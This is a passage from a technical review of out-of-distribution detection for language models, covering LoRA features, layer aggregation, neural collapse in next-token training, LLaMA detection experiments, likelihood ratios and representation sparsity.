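| College biology | 0.774 | 0.890 |
| Computer science | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| Law | 0.999 | 0.994 |

The LoRA vectors helped most with medical questions from the other collection, which looked more familiar at the last layer than new questions from the training source. But the comparison replaces ordinary hidden states with LoRA's intermediate results and also replaces one layer with all of them, so the gain may come from combining layers. The relative Mahalanobis score also removed much of the problem, raising the last layer's AUROC on anatomy to 0.730. Here the score subtracted a distance computed from a second medical dataset.

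*LoRA-BAM* (Wu, Duan and colleagues, 2025) used LoRA vectors from a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, and got weaker results with the Mahalanobis score. With a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar questions, the score rejected only 25% of anatomy questions and 35% of nutrition questions. The paper's own detector groups the familiar vectors into clusters, draws a box around each cluster and rejects any text whose vector falls outside all the boxes. It rejected 55% of the anatomy questions and 91% of the nutrition questions.

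The box detector depended on an extra training loss that pulls a question and its paraphrase together, but this loss barely changed the Mahalanobis results on the same two subjects. Shaping the vectors during fine-tuning may therefore help one detector and not another. Each subject had only 100 test questions, so small differences between the methods mean little. Neither this study nor the one on Llama-2 included a fully fine-tuned model, so it is unclear whether LoRA preserves more of the information needed to recognise a new source than full fine-tuning does.

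### Combining layers

Earlier layers may keep general information that a detector needs even if the last layer has lost it. *VI-OOD* (2024) measured detection at each of the 24 layers of a fine-tuned RoBERTa-large. Intermediate layers did better than the last one with all four detection methods it tried, and the best results came from layers 9 to 13. For classification, the last layer is usually better.

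The best layer depends on the unfamiliar data, which is not known in advance. *Unsupervised Layer-wise Score Aggregation for Textual OOD Detection* (2023) therefore computes a score at every layer and combines the scores using only familiar texts. It tests this on fine-tuned BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa models, with more than 180 pairs of datasets in four languages. One of its methods, an isolation forest, splits the familiar texts' lists of scores at random and treats a new list as unusual if it takes only a few splits to isolate it.

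Averaged over all pairs and models, the Mahalanobis score on the last layer had an AUROC of 0.92 and an FPR95 of 25%. The isolation forest improved this to 0.94 and 19%. Simply averaging the Mahalanobis scores over the layers was much worse, at 0.74 and 59%, probably because scores from different layers have different scales, a problem GNOME solves by standardising.

The best of the study's 24 combinations reached an AUROC of 0.99 and an FPR95 of 2%. It computed a text's cosine similarity to the nearest training text at each layer, then measured how central that list of similarities was among the lists for familiar texts. These results are probably somewhat optimistic because the best combination was picked using the test data. The same way of combining layers reached an AUROC of only 0.81 with Mahalanobis scores.

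*Out-of-Distribution Detection by Leveraging Between-Layer Transformation Smoothness* uses the changes between layers, instead of each layer's separate score, to detect unfamiliar texts. In fine-tuned classifiers, the mapping from one layer to the next is smoother around familiar texts, so a small change in the input vector changes the output less than it would around unfamiliar ones. For unfamiliar texts, fine-tuning left the mapping about as sharp as before on simple datasets and made it sharper on more complex ones, so fine-tuning can create evidence of unfamiliarity as well as remove it.

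Averaging token vectors can also hide evidence that a text is unfamiliar. *AP-OOD* replaces the average with a learned combination of the vectors. This reduced FPR95 from 27.8% to 4.7% on a news summarisation task, but only from 77.1% to 70.4% on English–French translation.

Most of the evidence for combining layers uses texts from other datasets. Rashwan and colleagues' comparison on unseen intents included a detector with the same all-layer design as the one in *Unsupervised Out-of-Domain Detection via Pre-trained Transformers*. On CLINC150, its average F1 for unknown requests was 66%, while several detectors trained on the intent labels reached 87% to 90%. The all-layer detector scored 85% when a quarter of the intents were known, but 51% when three quarters were known. The comparison does not isolate the effect of combining layers, because this detector also does not use the intent labels.

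## Measurements of collapse in models trained to predict the next token

Large language models learn mostly by predicting the next token, without task labels. A detector that uses a frozen model depends on the vectors this training produces. These vectors can collapse only if something in the training serves as a class. Researchers have defined classes by the next token, the set of tokens that could come next, or shared meaning.

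### Next-token prediction as classification

At each position in a text, a next-token model computes a hidden state and multiplies it by a weight vector for each token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns the results into probabilities, as in a text classifier. One can therefore treat each vocabulary token as a class. The input is the context, which is all the text up to that position, and the label is the token that follows. A single text supplies members of many classes. In "The cat sat on the mat", the context "The cat sat" belongs to the class "on", and "The cat sat on the" belongs to the class "mat".

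This kind of training fails all four of the usual conditions for collapse. Wu and Papyan illustrate this with TinyStories, a collection of simple stories that GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote using about 1,500 words a child might know:

- **Too many classes:** the stories contain 29,233 different tokens, while the hidden states in the study have at most 1,024 entries. Perfect NC2 would allow no more than 1,025 classes.
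- **Unequal classes:** a token has 16,000 examples on average, with a standard deviation of over 32,000.
- **Ambiguous contexts:** more than half of the sequences begin with "Once upon a time", but only three-quarters of these continue with a comma.
- **Short training:** most language models see their data only a few times, so they stop long before their training error approaches zero.

Complete collapse is impossible, however long training lasts, because different tokens can follow the same context. When a text begins with "Once upon a time", the model always computes the same vector at the end of that phrase. The vector belongs to the comma's class if a comma comes next and to another class if a different token does. It cannot equal the means of several classes unless those means coincide.

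### Trends in models of different sizes

Wu and Papyan measured how far 230 small models moved towards collapse. The models had 3.4 to 205 million parameters, 1 to 12 layers and hidden states with 64 to 1,024 entries. Each model trained for one, three or ten passes through TinyStories, with weak or strong weight decay.

The usual measures needed changes. For NC1, Wu and Papyan compare the classes in pairs and average the following quantity over all pairs:

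(σ_c² + σ_c'²) / (2 ‖μ_c − μ_c'‖⁴)

Here σ_c² is the average squared distance of class c's vectors from their mean μ_c. For NC2, they measure how much the lengths of the class means and the cosines between them vary. They also measure how evenly the means spread over a sphere, which makes sense even with far more classes than dimensions. For NC3, they measure the cosine between each class mean and its weight vector, and how much this cosine varies from token to token. For NC4, they count how often choosing the nearest class mean gives the same token as the model's output layer.

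NC1 fell sharply as models grew, more with width than with depth. Larger models also had more evenly spread class means, and the nearest-mean rule matched the output layer's prediction more often. Stronger weight decay strengthened these trends. The class means did not become better aligned with their weight vectors as the models grew, but the alignment varied less between tokens.

Part of the NC1 trend may come from the formula. Unlike standard NC1, this version changes if all vectors are scaled up by the same factor, because it divides a squared distance by a distance to the fourth power. If the entries of a vector have the same typical size in narrow and wide models, squared distances grow 16-fold between 64 and 1,024 entries. The measure then falls 16-fold even if the clusters are no tighter relative to the distances between them. Wu and Papyan did find longer class means in wider and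 longer-trained models.

Greater width also makes directions look more evenly spread. The cosine between two random directions has a standard deviation of 0.125 in 64 dimensions and 0.031 in 1,024, so even random class means would be closer to perpendicular in a wider model.

The average cosine is no better evidence here than for the intent classifiers, because centring alone fixes it at −1/(C − 1) when the class means are equally long. With 29,233 classes, that is about −0.00003. Wu and Papyan found that the average levelled off near 0.001 in larger models, but an average this close to zero provides almost no evidence about whether the angles are equal.

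They rely instead on the variation of the cosines, which is a better test in principle, but they divide the standard deviation by the average. If the standard deviation stayed at 0.05 while the average fell from 0.01 to 0.001, their measure would rise from 5 to 50. The measure did rise with model size, but this does not necessarily mean that the angles became less equal.

The agreement between the nearest-mean rule and the output layer avoids these problems, since stretching all the vectors does not change which mean is nearest. This agreement is the strongest evidence that larger models move towards some form of collapse.

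### The test with 21 random seeds

Larger models predict better and also score higher on several collapse measures, so a correlation between prediction and collapse could reflect size alone. To remove this influence, Wu and Papyan trained 21 copies of one two-layer model for a single pass, changing only the order of the training data. They compared each collapse measure with the loss on validation data, and used a permutation test, shuffling the pairings 10,000 times, to estimate how often chance alone would produce a correlation as strong as the one observed.

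| Measure | Share of variation in loss explained (R²) | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Tightness of classes (NC1) | 0.19 | 0.0485 |
| Equal lengths (NC2) | 0.03 | 0.4870 |
| Equal angles (NC2) | 0.22 | 0.0317 |
| Even spread over a sphere | 0.49 | 0.0002 |
| Alignment with weight vectors (NC3) | 0.32 | 0.0063 |
| Variation in alignment | 0.00004 | 0.9784 |
| Agreement with nearest mean (NC4) | 0.49 | 0.0001 |

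Five of the seven p-values are below 0.05. Running seven tests makes it more likely that at least one falls below 0.05 by chance, and a standard correction for this lowers the threshold to about 0.007. Alignment, even spread and nearest-mean agreement meet the stricter threshold, but the tightness of the classes does not.

Alignment did not improve with model size, but it correlates with loss among models of the same size. The variation in alignment did improve with size, but it does not correlate with loss within a single size. A trend across sizes is therefore a poor guide to how models of the same size differ.

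All 21 models are tiny by current standards, and *Disentangling Geometry, Performance, and Training in Language Models* (2026) gives reason for caution with larger ones. It analyses 108 OLMo models, focusing on the effective rank of the output layer's weights, which is roughly the number of directions the weights use. Models with a higher effective rank usually performed better, but there were many exceptions on five tasks. The geometry of the final hidden states did not reliably predict performance either. Effective rank was a better indicator of the training settings than of performance.

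Changing the architecture comes closer to testing cause and effect. Zhang and Papyan (2026), in *Laplacian Heads Improve Transformers by Smoothing Token Representations*, modified the attention heads, the parts of a transformer that mix information between positions. A standard head computes a weighted average over positions, while their version computes the difference between each position's vector and that average, so the model can directly reduce or increase that difference.

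Zhang and Papyan trained models with 135 million, 477 million and 1.45 billion parameters. Replacing all the heads lowered the validation loss by 0.4%, 0.7% and 0.9%. In the largest model, the share of variance within next-token classes fell and the share between them rose. These shares do not depend on the length of the vectors, so they avoid the scaling problem in Wu and Papyan's NC1 measure. The experiment does not prove that tighter classes caused the better predictions, because the new heads also changed other properties of the vectors.

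### Why some spread must remain

A model needs differences between hidden states to represent different probabilities. This limits collapse even among contexts that allow exactly the same next tokens.

Zhao, Behnia and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction*, use the set of possible next tokens to define a class. They analyse a simplified model with freely adjustable vectors that have at least as many entries as the vocabulary has tokens. As the penalty on large values shrinks to zero, contexts with the same set of possible next tokens end up pointing in the same direction. Their vectors do not become identical, however. For any two tokens a and b that can follow a context with vector h,

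(w_a − w_b)ᵀ h = log(p_a / p_b)

where w_a and w_b are the tokens' weight vectors, and p_a and p_b are their probabilities after that context. The vectors keep growing along their shared direction, so the angle between them approaches zero while differences in probability remain encoded in other directions.

Zhao and colleagues tested their predictions on a four-layer transformer with a vocabulary of 104 tokens and 128-dimensional vectors, trained until its loss was almost at the minimum. The model's geometry closely matched the predictions. Large language models have far more tokens than dimensions, and their training stops well short of the minimum loss, so the prediction about angles may not hold for them.

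If p_a and p_b are the model's own probabilities and the output layer has no bias terms, the equation follows directly from the softmax formula and needs none of these assumptions. Whenever context changes the odds between tokens a and b, the hidden state must move along w_a − w_b.

This leads to a lower bound on the spread. Consider contexts in which the next token is either a or b:

- q is the model's probability of a, given that the next token is one of the two, and q̄ is its average over the contexts.
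- I is the information that the context provides about the choice, measured in nats (one bit is about 0.69 nats).
- R is the length of w_a − w_b.
- D is the average squared distance of the hidden states from their mean.

The derivation takes three steps:

1. A standard inequality limits the information by the variance of q: I ≤ Var(q) / (q̄(1 − q̄)).
2. A probability changes at most a quarter as fast as the logarithm of its odds, so Var(q) ≤ Var(log-odds) / 16.
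3. The log-odds vary only if the vectors vary along w_a − w_b, so Var(log-odds) ≤ R²D.

Combining them gives

D ≥ 16 q̄(1 − q̄) I / R²

Suppose a model must choose between "he" and "she". It gives "he" a probability of 0.9 in half of the contexts and 0.1 in the other half, so the context provides 0.37 nats of information about the choice. With R = 1, the bound requires a spread of at least 1.47. The bound is loose, because the actual log-odds of +2.2 and −2.2 need a spread of at least 4.83, but it is positive whenever the context affects the choice.

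The bound applies to a category that contains both tokens, such as pronouns. Each token's own class can still be tight, because a large distance between the "he" contexts and the "she" contexts would satisfy the bound. Wu and Papyan measured single-token classes, so their evidence of partial collapse does not contradict it. The obstacle to collapse for single-token classes is that one context can belong to several of them.

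Interpretations of the remaining spread differ. Wu and Papyan describe ambiguous contexts as a possible source of irreducible noise, and they list short training among the reasons not to expect full collapse. The bound, however, shows that the model uses some of the spread within a broader category to make predictions. Further training cannot remove that spread without making the predictions worse, unless the weight vectors move further apart. R then grows, and smaller differences between hidden states can produce the same odds.

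### Changes during pretraining

Vectors may also group by meaning before they group by label. Zhao, Papadimitriou and Thrampoulidis (2026), in *Structure Before Collapse*, tested this with small artificial languages in which every context has one correct continuation. In the simplest language, each input has a unique number, a shade of red or blue, and a variant of one of four shapes. The label combines the color and shape, such as "red circle". Neural collapse theory predicts that the eight labels end up equally far apart, with red circles no closer to red squares than to blue stars.

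After 30 passes through the data, the vectors reflected shared colours and shapes. By 10,000 passes, this structure had weakened and the vectors had moved towards the evenly spaced arrangement. Larger models showed both stages more clearly, so a lack of capacity did not cause the early grouping. In two more complex languages, the model also grouped contexts by meaning early on, but some of that structure was still visible at the end.

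Models may learn broad distinctions first because these account for more of the pattern in the data. In *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025) decompose a table of which words can follow which contexts into components. For a small set of sentences about living things, the largest component separates plants from animals, and the next separates mammals from other animals. A simplified model learns the larger components faster.

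These results suggest that training of a real language model may end while much of its semantic structure is still intact. This is an inference from models trained on artificial languages, with thousands of passes over the same examples, whereas real language models are trained mostly on new text.

Checkpoints of real models, saved at intervals during pretraining, show a less simple course. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured the effective rank of last-token vectors in two model families, Pythia and OLMo. If p_i is the share of variance in direction i, effective rank is

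exp(−Σ_i p_i ln p_i)

Ten equally used directions give a value of 10. Two directions with 90% and 10% of the variance give about 1.4.

Effective rank dropped quickly at the start of pretraining, then grew two- to threefold, and later fell again, while the loss decreased almost steadily. The late fall is not evidence of neural collapse, because effective rank does not depend on classes, and vectors can concentrate in fewer directions while their classes still overlap.

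Li and colleagues reproduced the three phases in a small linear model. The late compression appeared only when some classes were much more common than others and the vectors had fewer entries than there were classes. These are two of the conditions that prevent standard neural collapse, so compression in a language model may have a different cause from collapse in a balanced classifier.

Directions with little variance still mattered for accuracy. When Li and colleagues kept only the ten highest-variance directions in OLMo-2-7B, its accuracy on science questions fell from 97.0% to 15.5%. When they removed those ten and kept the rest, accuracy was 96.6%. This is a reason not to discard low-variance directions as noise when detecting unfamiliar text, although Li and colleagues did not test detection.

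In an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, further training on example responses raised effective rank, as did training on human preferences, but reinforcement learning with automatically checked answers lowered it. Fine-tuning a chat model therefore may not compress its vectors the way fine-tuning a classifier on a few labels does.

### Consequences for novelty detection

Pretraining does not collapse a model's hidden states onto a user's task classes, because the model is not trained on those classes. In a banking assistant, the task classes might include "the customer wants to report fraud", but pretraining uses classes such as "the next token is a comma". The class means that Uppaal and colleagues estimated with the pretrained model therefore describe only where each class happens to lie, without any training having pulled the texts towards those means.

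The spread around these means may contain the information about source and style that a detector needs. This is an inference from the geometry, but the softmax equation gives a reason to expect it. Suppose that after "I loved this", the model gives "film" 20 times the probability of "book" on one website, and the reverse on another. The log-odds differ by about 6, so the hidden states for the two websites must be at least 6/R apart. A sentiment classifier doesn't need to separate them, because the label is "positive" on both websites.

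The argument guarantees that a difference exists, but a detector may still miss it. The equation applies to the final vector at a position where the source affects the next token. At the end of a customer's message, the source may have little effect on the next token. Averaging over tokens includes more positions, but it can dilute a difference that appears at only a few. The argument applies less directly to RoBERTa, the model used for much of the evidence on frozen features, because RoBERTa fills in missing words and processes its hidden states further before choosing a token.

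The benefit also depends on the direction of the variation. Differences between sources help a detector, but they are harder to detect when the familiar texts vary in the same direction. A pretrained model's varied hidden states should therefore be most useful when the familiar data come from one narrow source. This fits the weak results in *AP-OOD* with the Pile, which combines many sources.

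## Detection experiments on large generative language models

Most of the evidence so far comes from the encoders BERT and RoBERTa, which have at most a few hundred million parameters and process text in both directions. Large language models have billions of parameters, process text from left to right and usually generate their answers as text instead of using a classification layer. As with the encoders, frozen large models separate texts from different datasets very well, and fine-tuning helps to detect new classes. Whether fine-tuning also makes large models less able to detect text from new sources seems to depend on the fine-tuning method. The main study did not test background shift, on which the encoders did worst.

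### Frozen and fine-tuned LLaMA models

Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, tested four sizes of LLaMA, a family of next-token models with 7 to 65 billion parameters. They represented each text by its last token's vector. When SST-2 or 20 Newsgroups was the familiar data, they took unfamiliar texts from other datasets, such as image captions and factual questions. For new-class shift, they used the banking and travel requests in CLINC150 and held back half of the intents in each group. The table shows AUROC for the Mahalanobis score.

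| Familiar data | Unfamiliar data | Frozen 7B | Frozen 13B | Frozen 30B | Frozen 65B | Fine-tuned 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | other datasets | 0.991 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.991 | 0.993 |
| 20 Newsgroups | other datasets | 0.997 | 0.996 | 0.995 | 1.000 | 0.995 |
| CLINC150, banking | held-back intents | 0.896 | 0.905 | 0.895 | 0.951 | 0.958 |
| CLINC150, travel | held-back intents | 0.895 | 0.942 | 0.926 | 0.959 | 0.980 |

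Every frozen model separated different datasets almost perfectly. Text length is less likely to explain this result for SST-2 than for 20 Newsgroups, because the image captions are about as short as SST-2's film reviews.

Held-back intents were harder to detect. In the banking test, the frozen 7B model accepted 57% of them as familiar at the usual threshold, and the frozen 65B model accepted 26%. Detection generally improved with model size, but the 30B model did slightly worse than the 13B model in both groups. The fine-tuned 7B model had a higher AUROC than the frozen 65B model on both tests, with about a ninth of the parameters.

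A fine-tuned RoBERTa-large reached only 0.821 on the same banking test. It classified most questions about a bill's balance as questions about an account balance. LLaMA usually distinguished the two, but it still misclassified "what is the balance on my bills".

Compressing a model to save memory can make detection less accurate. Storing the frozen 7B model's numbers in 16 bits instead of 32 hardly changed the AUROC on SST-2, but storing them in 8 bits lowered it from 0.991 to 0.955.

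### Writing the class name or adding a classification layer

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned LLaMA with LoRA to write the name of the class. They placed each text in a short template that ends where the answer should begin, and trained the model to continue with, for example, "positive". For comparison, they replaced the output layer with an ordinary classification layer. They ran this comparison only on SST-2 and reported the results as curves. The distance scores got worse during training with the classification layer, as they do in encoders, but stayed stable when the model wrote the class name.

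Their explanation is that the familiar texts still form class clusters when the model writes the answer, while the unfamiliar texts lie outside those clusters. Two-dimensional plots of the vectors are consistent with this, although such plots can distort distances. If the explanation is right, it is further evidence that tight clusters are not harmful in themselves.

Kumar and colleagues' analysis of feature distortion suggests why the two methods might differ. It assumes an output layer that starts at random values or zero, as a new classification layer does. A model that writes the class name keeps its pretrained output layer, which already turns hidden states into words, so the hidden states may need to change less. Liu and colleagues did not test this explanation.

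The result also doesn't cover background shift, where unfamiliar text comes from a different source but belongs to the same task. The researchers did not use IMDB as unfamiliar data for the SST-2 model because both datasets are about sentiment, and this removed the only background-shift pair from their tests. Chen and colleagues' SST-2 classifier was much worse at rejecting IMDB reviews than texts from other tasks. A large generative model may likewise detect texts from other tasks but still struggle to detect background shift.

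A model can detect new intents without writing out the class name. Cho and colleagues' GPT-J, which used a classification layer instead, detected banking intents held back from training about as well as the fine-tuned LLaMA did, though the set-ups differed.

### Is cosine distance the best score?

Liu and colleagues conclude that a simple cosine distance works better than the other detectors. This score uses the cosine between a new text's vector and the most similar familiar vector, so it amounts to the nearest-neighbour score with k = 1. For vectors of length one, the squared Euclidean distance is 2 − 2 cos, so both measures rank texts in the same order.

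With plenty of familiar data, their own results do not support the conclusion. Across 16 combinations of a frozen model and a familiar dataset, the Mahalanobis score had the higher AUROC in ten and cosine distance in five, with one tie. Most differences were below 0.01.

Cosine distance is clearly better than the Mahalanobis score when familiar examples are scarce. With five examples per banking intent, cosine distance had an AUROC of 0.962 and the Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.863. With one example per class, cosine distance stayed between 0.905 and 0.991 on all four datasets, while the Mahalanobis score was exactly 0.5 on each. Subtracting a class mean from the only example in that class leaves zero, so every entry of the estimated covariance matrix is zero and every text gets the same score.

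Liu and colleagues instead attribute the success of cosine distance to LLaMA's vectors pointing in more varied directions than RoBERTa's. They found that the average cosine between the vectors of different sentences in CLINC150 was 0.47 for LLaMA-7B (an angle of about 62 degrees) and 0.999 for RoBERTa-large (about 2.4 degrees). Vectors spread evenly in all directions would have an average cosine near zero, so LLaMA's are only partly spread out.

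A narrow cone does not prevent detection by cosine, however. AUROC depends on the order of the scores, so cosine distance can separate familiar from unfamiliar text even when the angles are small. When Liu and colleagues applied cosine distance to a frozen RoBERTa-large with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data, the AUROC was 0.998, the same as LLaMA-7B's. On SST-2, RoBERTa's AUROC was lower than LLaMA's with cosine distance (0.919 against 0.990), but it was also lower with the Mahalanobis score (0.971 against 0.991). The direction that all vectors share does not affect the Mahalanobis score, so part of LLaMA's advantage must come from something other than the narrow cone.

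### Summaries and translations

When a model summarises or translates a text, a detector can check both the input and the output. *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models* (Ren, Luo and colleagues, 2022) used both, with PEGASUS, a summariser trained on BBC news articles, and a translator trained on English–French sentence pairs. Each model has an encoder, which reads the input, and a decoder, which writes the output, and both models are far smaller than LLaMA.

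They averaged the encoder's final vectors to represent the input and the decoder's final vectors to represent the output. For each average, they fitted a mean μ and a covariance Σ to the task's training texts. They fitted a second pair, μ_bg and Σ_bg, to a broad collection of web text, and subtracted one Mahalanobis distance from the other:

Relative score(v) = (v − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (v − μ) − (v − μ_bg)ᵀ Σ_bg⁻¹ (v − μ_bg)

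A positive score means that the text fits the web background better than it fits the task. The relative score for classifiers subtracts the distance to the overall mean of the familiar data, which can cancel evidence of a new source. This score instead subtracts the distance to the web background, so a text that departs from the BBC's style towards ordinary web text gets a higher score.

The table shows AUROC. The perplexity is that of the model's own output.

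| Unfamiliar data | Perplexity | Input, Mahalanobis | Input, relative | Output, Mahalanobis | Output, relative |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN and Daily Mail articles | 0.424 | 0.651 | 0.828 | 0.944 | 0.958 |
| Newsroom (38 publishers) | 0.665 | 0.799 | 0.930 | 0.933 | 0.962 |
| Reddit stories | 0.909 | 0.974 | 0.998 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
| Casual dialogues | 0.851 | 0.995 | 0.999 | 0.985 | 0.998 |
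| Translation, IT | 0.343 | 0.828 | 0.959 | 0.900 | 0.951 |
| Translation, medical | 0.363 | 0.704 | 0.840 | 0.784 | 0.845 |
| Translation, law | 0.392 | 0.511 | 0.389 | 0.482 | 0.355 |

News from another publisher, a case of background shift, was the hardest to detect from the summariser's input vectors. It was easier to detect from the outputs. A common failure on CNN articles was the summary "All images are copyrighted", which looks nothing like a BBC summary.

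Averaging over tokens may partly explain why detection is weak on inputs. *AP-OOD* gives an example with two-token texts. Familiar texts have one token near (1, 1) and one near (−1, −1), while unfamiliar texts have one near (−1, 1) and one near (1, −1). Every average lies near the origin, so no score on the averages can separate the groups. On a PEGASUS model trained on the same BBC articles, the Mahalanobis score of the averaged input accepted 92% of the CNN and Daily Mail articles as familiar at the usual threshold. The paper's learned combination of token vectors accepted 13% without using the web background.

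The two papers' results for perplexity in translation differ sharply. On IT texts, its AUROC was 0.343 in the older study and 0.913 in *AP-OOD*. The translation model was trained for two million steps in the older study and 100,000 in *AP-OOD*, so perplexity's poor performance may be specific to certain models.

### When to withhold an answer

Rejecting every unfamiliar input is wasteful if the model handles some of them well. Ren, Luo and colleagues therefore asked people to rate summaries of 100 articles from each of four sources on a scale from one to five. They compared these ratings with the scores using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree completely and 0 if they are unrelated.

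On BBC articles, the correlation (τ) with summary quality was 0.256 for perplexity and only 0.053 for the relative output score. With all four sources pooled, it was 0.300 for perplexity and 0.385 for the relative score. Distance helps identify texts from sources the model summarises badly, but it hardly helps find the bad summaries within a familiar source.

The combined score adds a text's percentile ranks for perplexity and distance, so a text in the 20th percentile for perplexity and the 90th for distance gets 110. This score raised τ to 0.415 on the pooled summaries. As the system withheld more outputs, it removed summaries of Reddit stories and dialogues first, and kept nearly all summaries of BBC and CNN articles until it was withholding about 30% of the total.

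None of the scores distinguished the legal texts from familiar text, which counts as a failure in a detection test. But these texts share more of their vocabulary with the training data than any other translation test set does, and the model translated them well, so a system meant to withhold bad translations should accept them.

### The likelihood ratio as a rival

A detector for a generative model can also do without hidden states. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues compare the probability that a pretrained model gives a text with the probability it gets from the same model after fine-tuning on familiar texts:

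S(x) = p_pre(x) / p_ft(x)

A high value marks a text as unfamiliar. The formula follows from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. If the distributions of familiar and unfamiliar texts were known, the best possible detector would be the ratio of a text's probabilities under the two. The distribution of unfamiliar texts is unknown, so the method uses the pretrained model's distribution instead, assuming that unfamiliar texts are ordinary human language.

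Suppose a familiar newsgroup post of 200 tokens has a log-probability of −600 under the pretrained model and −540 under the fine-tuned one, while an unfamiliar film review of 10 tokens has log-probabilities of −40 and −45. The fine-tuned model's probability alone makes the review look more familiar because it is shorter. The logarithm of the ratio of pretrained to fine-tuned probability is −60 for the post and +5 for the review, so the ratio correctly ranks the review as less familiar.

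The ratio still depends on length because every token adds to the sum. A familiar post with half as many tokens would score only about −30. Short familiar texts are therefore harder to recognise than long ones.

With Llama 2 models of 7 and 13 billion parameters, the ratio had an AUROC of 1.000 on all seven pairs with 20 Newsgroups as the familiar data. Distances in a frozen RoBERTa were nearly perfect on the same pairs, so these tests cannot rank the two methods. Tests on new classes are more informative:

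| Test | Ratio, 7B | Ratio, 13B | Fine-tuned RoBERTa, Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROSTD | 0.994 | 0.994 | 0.998 |
| SNIPS, two intents held back | 0.993 | 0.995 | 0.978 |
| CLINC150 | 0.917 | 0.915 | 0.982 |

Unlike the Llama models, RoBERTa had class labels. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that labels matter most for CLINC150 because it has 150 classes, while SNIPS has only five familiar ones here. Because the comparison changes the model, the training and the score at once, it cannot show whether hidden states contain more evidence than probabilities. Testing that would require computing a Mahalanobis score from the hidden states of the same fine-tuned Llama. As a rough substitute, Barkley and colleagues' largest frozen Qwen3 reached an AUROC of 0.903 on CLINC150, only slightly lower than the ratio achieved with a larger, fine-tuned model.

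The ratio also has trouble with short questions. In one test, the familiar texts were mathematics problems for MetaMath, a Llama 2 model fine-tuned to solve them, and the unfamiliar ones were general yes/no questions. The ratio for the question had an AUROC of 0.130, far worse than chance. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues then let the model answer before they judged whether the question was unfamiliar. For example, when asked whether the US has nuclear power plants, MetaMath calculated the percentage of states that have them. Using the ratio for the answer, given the question, raised the AUROC to 0.751.

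For a model fine-tuned on legal texts, the same version of the ratio scored 0.131 on those yes/no questions, while a ratio for the answer alone scored 0.888. Someone without unfamiliar examples to test on could not have known which version to use. The answer-only version scored above chance in the main tests but only 0.496 in an additional one.

### Unfamiliar to the task or to the model

The ratio assumes that the two models assign different probabilities to unfamiliar text, which is not always true of spam. Zhang, Xiao and colleagues fine-tuned the 7B model on legitimate messages only and used spam as the unfamiliar data. On Enron e-mails, the ratio scored 0.991, compared with 0.721 for the fine-tuned model's probability alone. On text messages, the ratio scored only 0.866, while the probability alone scored 0.960. Spam texts often contain deliberate misspellings meant to get past filters,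 which make them improbable under both models, so dividing one probability by the other removes the evidence that they are unfamiliar.

"Unfamiliar" can thus mean two things, as four texts that might reach a banking assistant show:

| Text | Unfamiliar to the task | Unfamiliar to the model |
|---|---|---|
| A request to change a PIN | no | no |
| A film review | yes | no |
| A request that uses the bank's new product codes | no | yes |
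| Spam with deliberate misspellings | yes | yes |

A low probability under the pretrained model is evidence that a text is unfamiliar to the model, while the ratio and distances from the task's own texts are evidence that it is unfamiliar to the task. *Useful Features, Backward Scores* (Saghir, 2026) explicitly uses the task-based definition.

Most test sets in this research can only measure how well a detector recognises text from outside the task, which may still be familiar to the model. 20 Newsgroups, SST-2 and IMDB were public for years before LLaMA was trained, and its web-scale pretraining data may well contain them or similar texts. A frozen LLaMA that separates film reviews from newsgroup posts was probably trained on plenty of both. Its high AUROC shows that the two sources occupy different regions of its hidden-state space, which is enough to keep an assistant within its intended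 scope but is little evidence of whether the model would answer badly.

It is difficult to test whether text is unfamiliar to a model because developers often keep their training data secret. *AP-OOD* adds that the data are so broad that text new to the model is hard to find, and that training has several phases, so it is unclear which phase should define what is familiar. *Domain Restriction via Multi SAE Layer Transitions* (2026) also describes the boundary between familiar and unfamiliar text as blurred. Its detector does not need to define that boundary because it learns how a frozen model's internal features change from layer to layer on the permitted texts. Unlike the likelihood ratio, it needs no fine-tuned copy of the model.

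Models with public training data allow a direct test. *AP-OOD* reports one on Pythia, which was trained on the Pile, and the Mahalanobis score did much worse there than it usually does when the familiar dataset is narrow.

### Sparser hidden states on harder inputs

*Farther the Shift, Sparser the Representation* (Jin, Yin and colleagues, 2026) examines familiarity to the model more directly. It measures how unevenly the last hidden state's magnitude is spread across its entries. Its main measure, top-k energy, is the share of the squared length that comes from the largest k% of entries. If a vector has nine entries of size 1 and one of size 3, the largest 10% contribute 9/18, or 50%. If all ten entries are equal, the share is 10%.

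In Qwen2.5 and Llama models, this share rose with harder mathematics problems, more answer options, longer contexts, and contexts that contradict what the model has learned. The change appeared mainly in the final layers.

The trend is clear across whole datasets but noisy for single inputs. Jin and colleagues report p-values below 10⁻¹¹⁷ for 10,000 mathematics problems, but with so many problems, a correlation of about 0.22 is enough for this. They also used sparsity to choose worked examples of matching difficulty for a prompt. With these examples, the model solved 76.6% of 500 test problems, compared with 75.2% for an existing method, a difference of seven problems.

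They attribute the pattern to familiarity, arguing that training gradually spreads the representation of well-learned inputs over more entries. To support this, they trained small models on an artificial network of facts. In the largest, with 1.34 billion parameters, the top 5% of entries held 29.6% of the energy for memorised facts and 30.1% for the hardest new ones. The three smaller models showed no clear trend.

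This evidence does not isolate the effect of familiarity. The hardest new facts were hard because several answers fitted the same question, so the difference may reflect ambiguity. Extra answer options also make a prompt longer, and longer contexts alone were associated with sparser states. The mathematical account attributes the early rise in sparsity to weight decay, but the models in the artificial-facts experiment were trained without it.

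Jin and colleagues did not test any detector, so the consequences for norm and residual scores have to be inferred. Top-k energy stays the same when the whole vector is scaled up or down, so it does not measure Euclidean length. The sum of absolute values, which NCI uses as its length term, depends on sparsity as well. For example, (1, 1, 1, 1) and (2, 0, 0, 0) both have Euclidean length 2, but their absolute values sum to 4 and 2. Jin and colleagues found smaller average absolute values on harder questions. A norm score based on this sum would therefore rate harder questions as less familiar, though the Euclidean length might not change.

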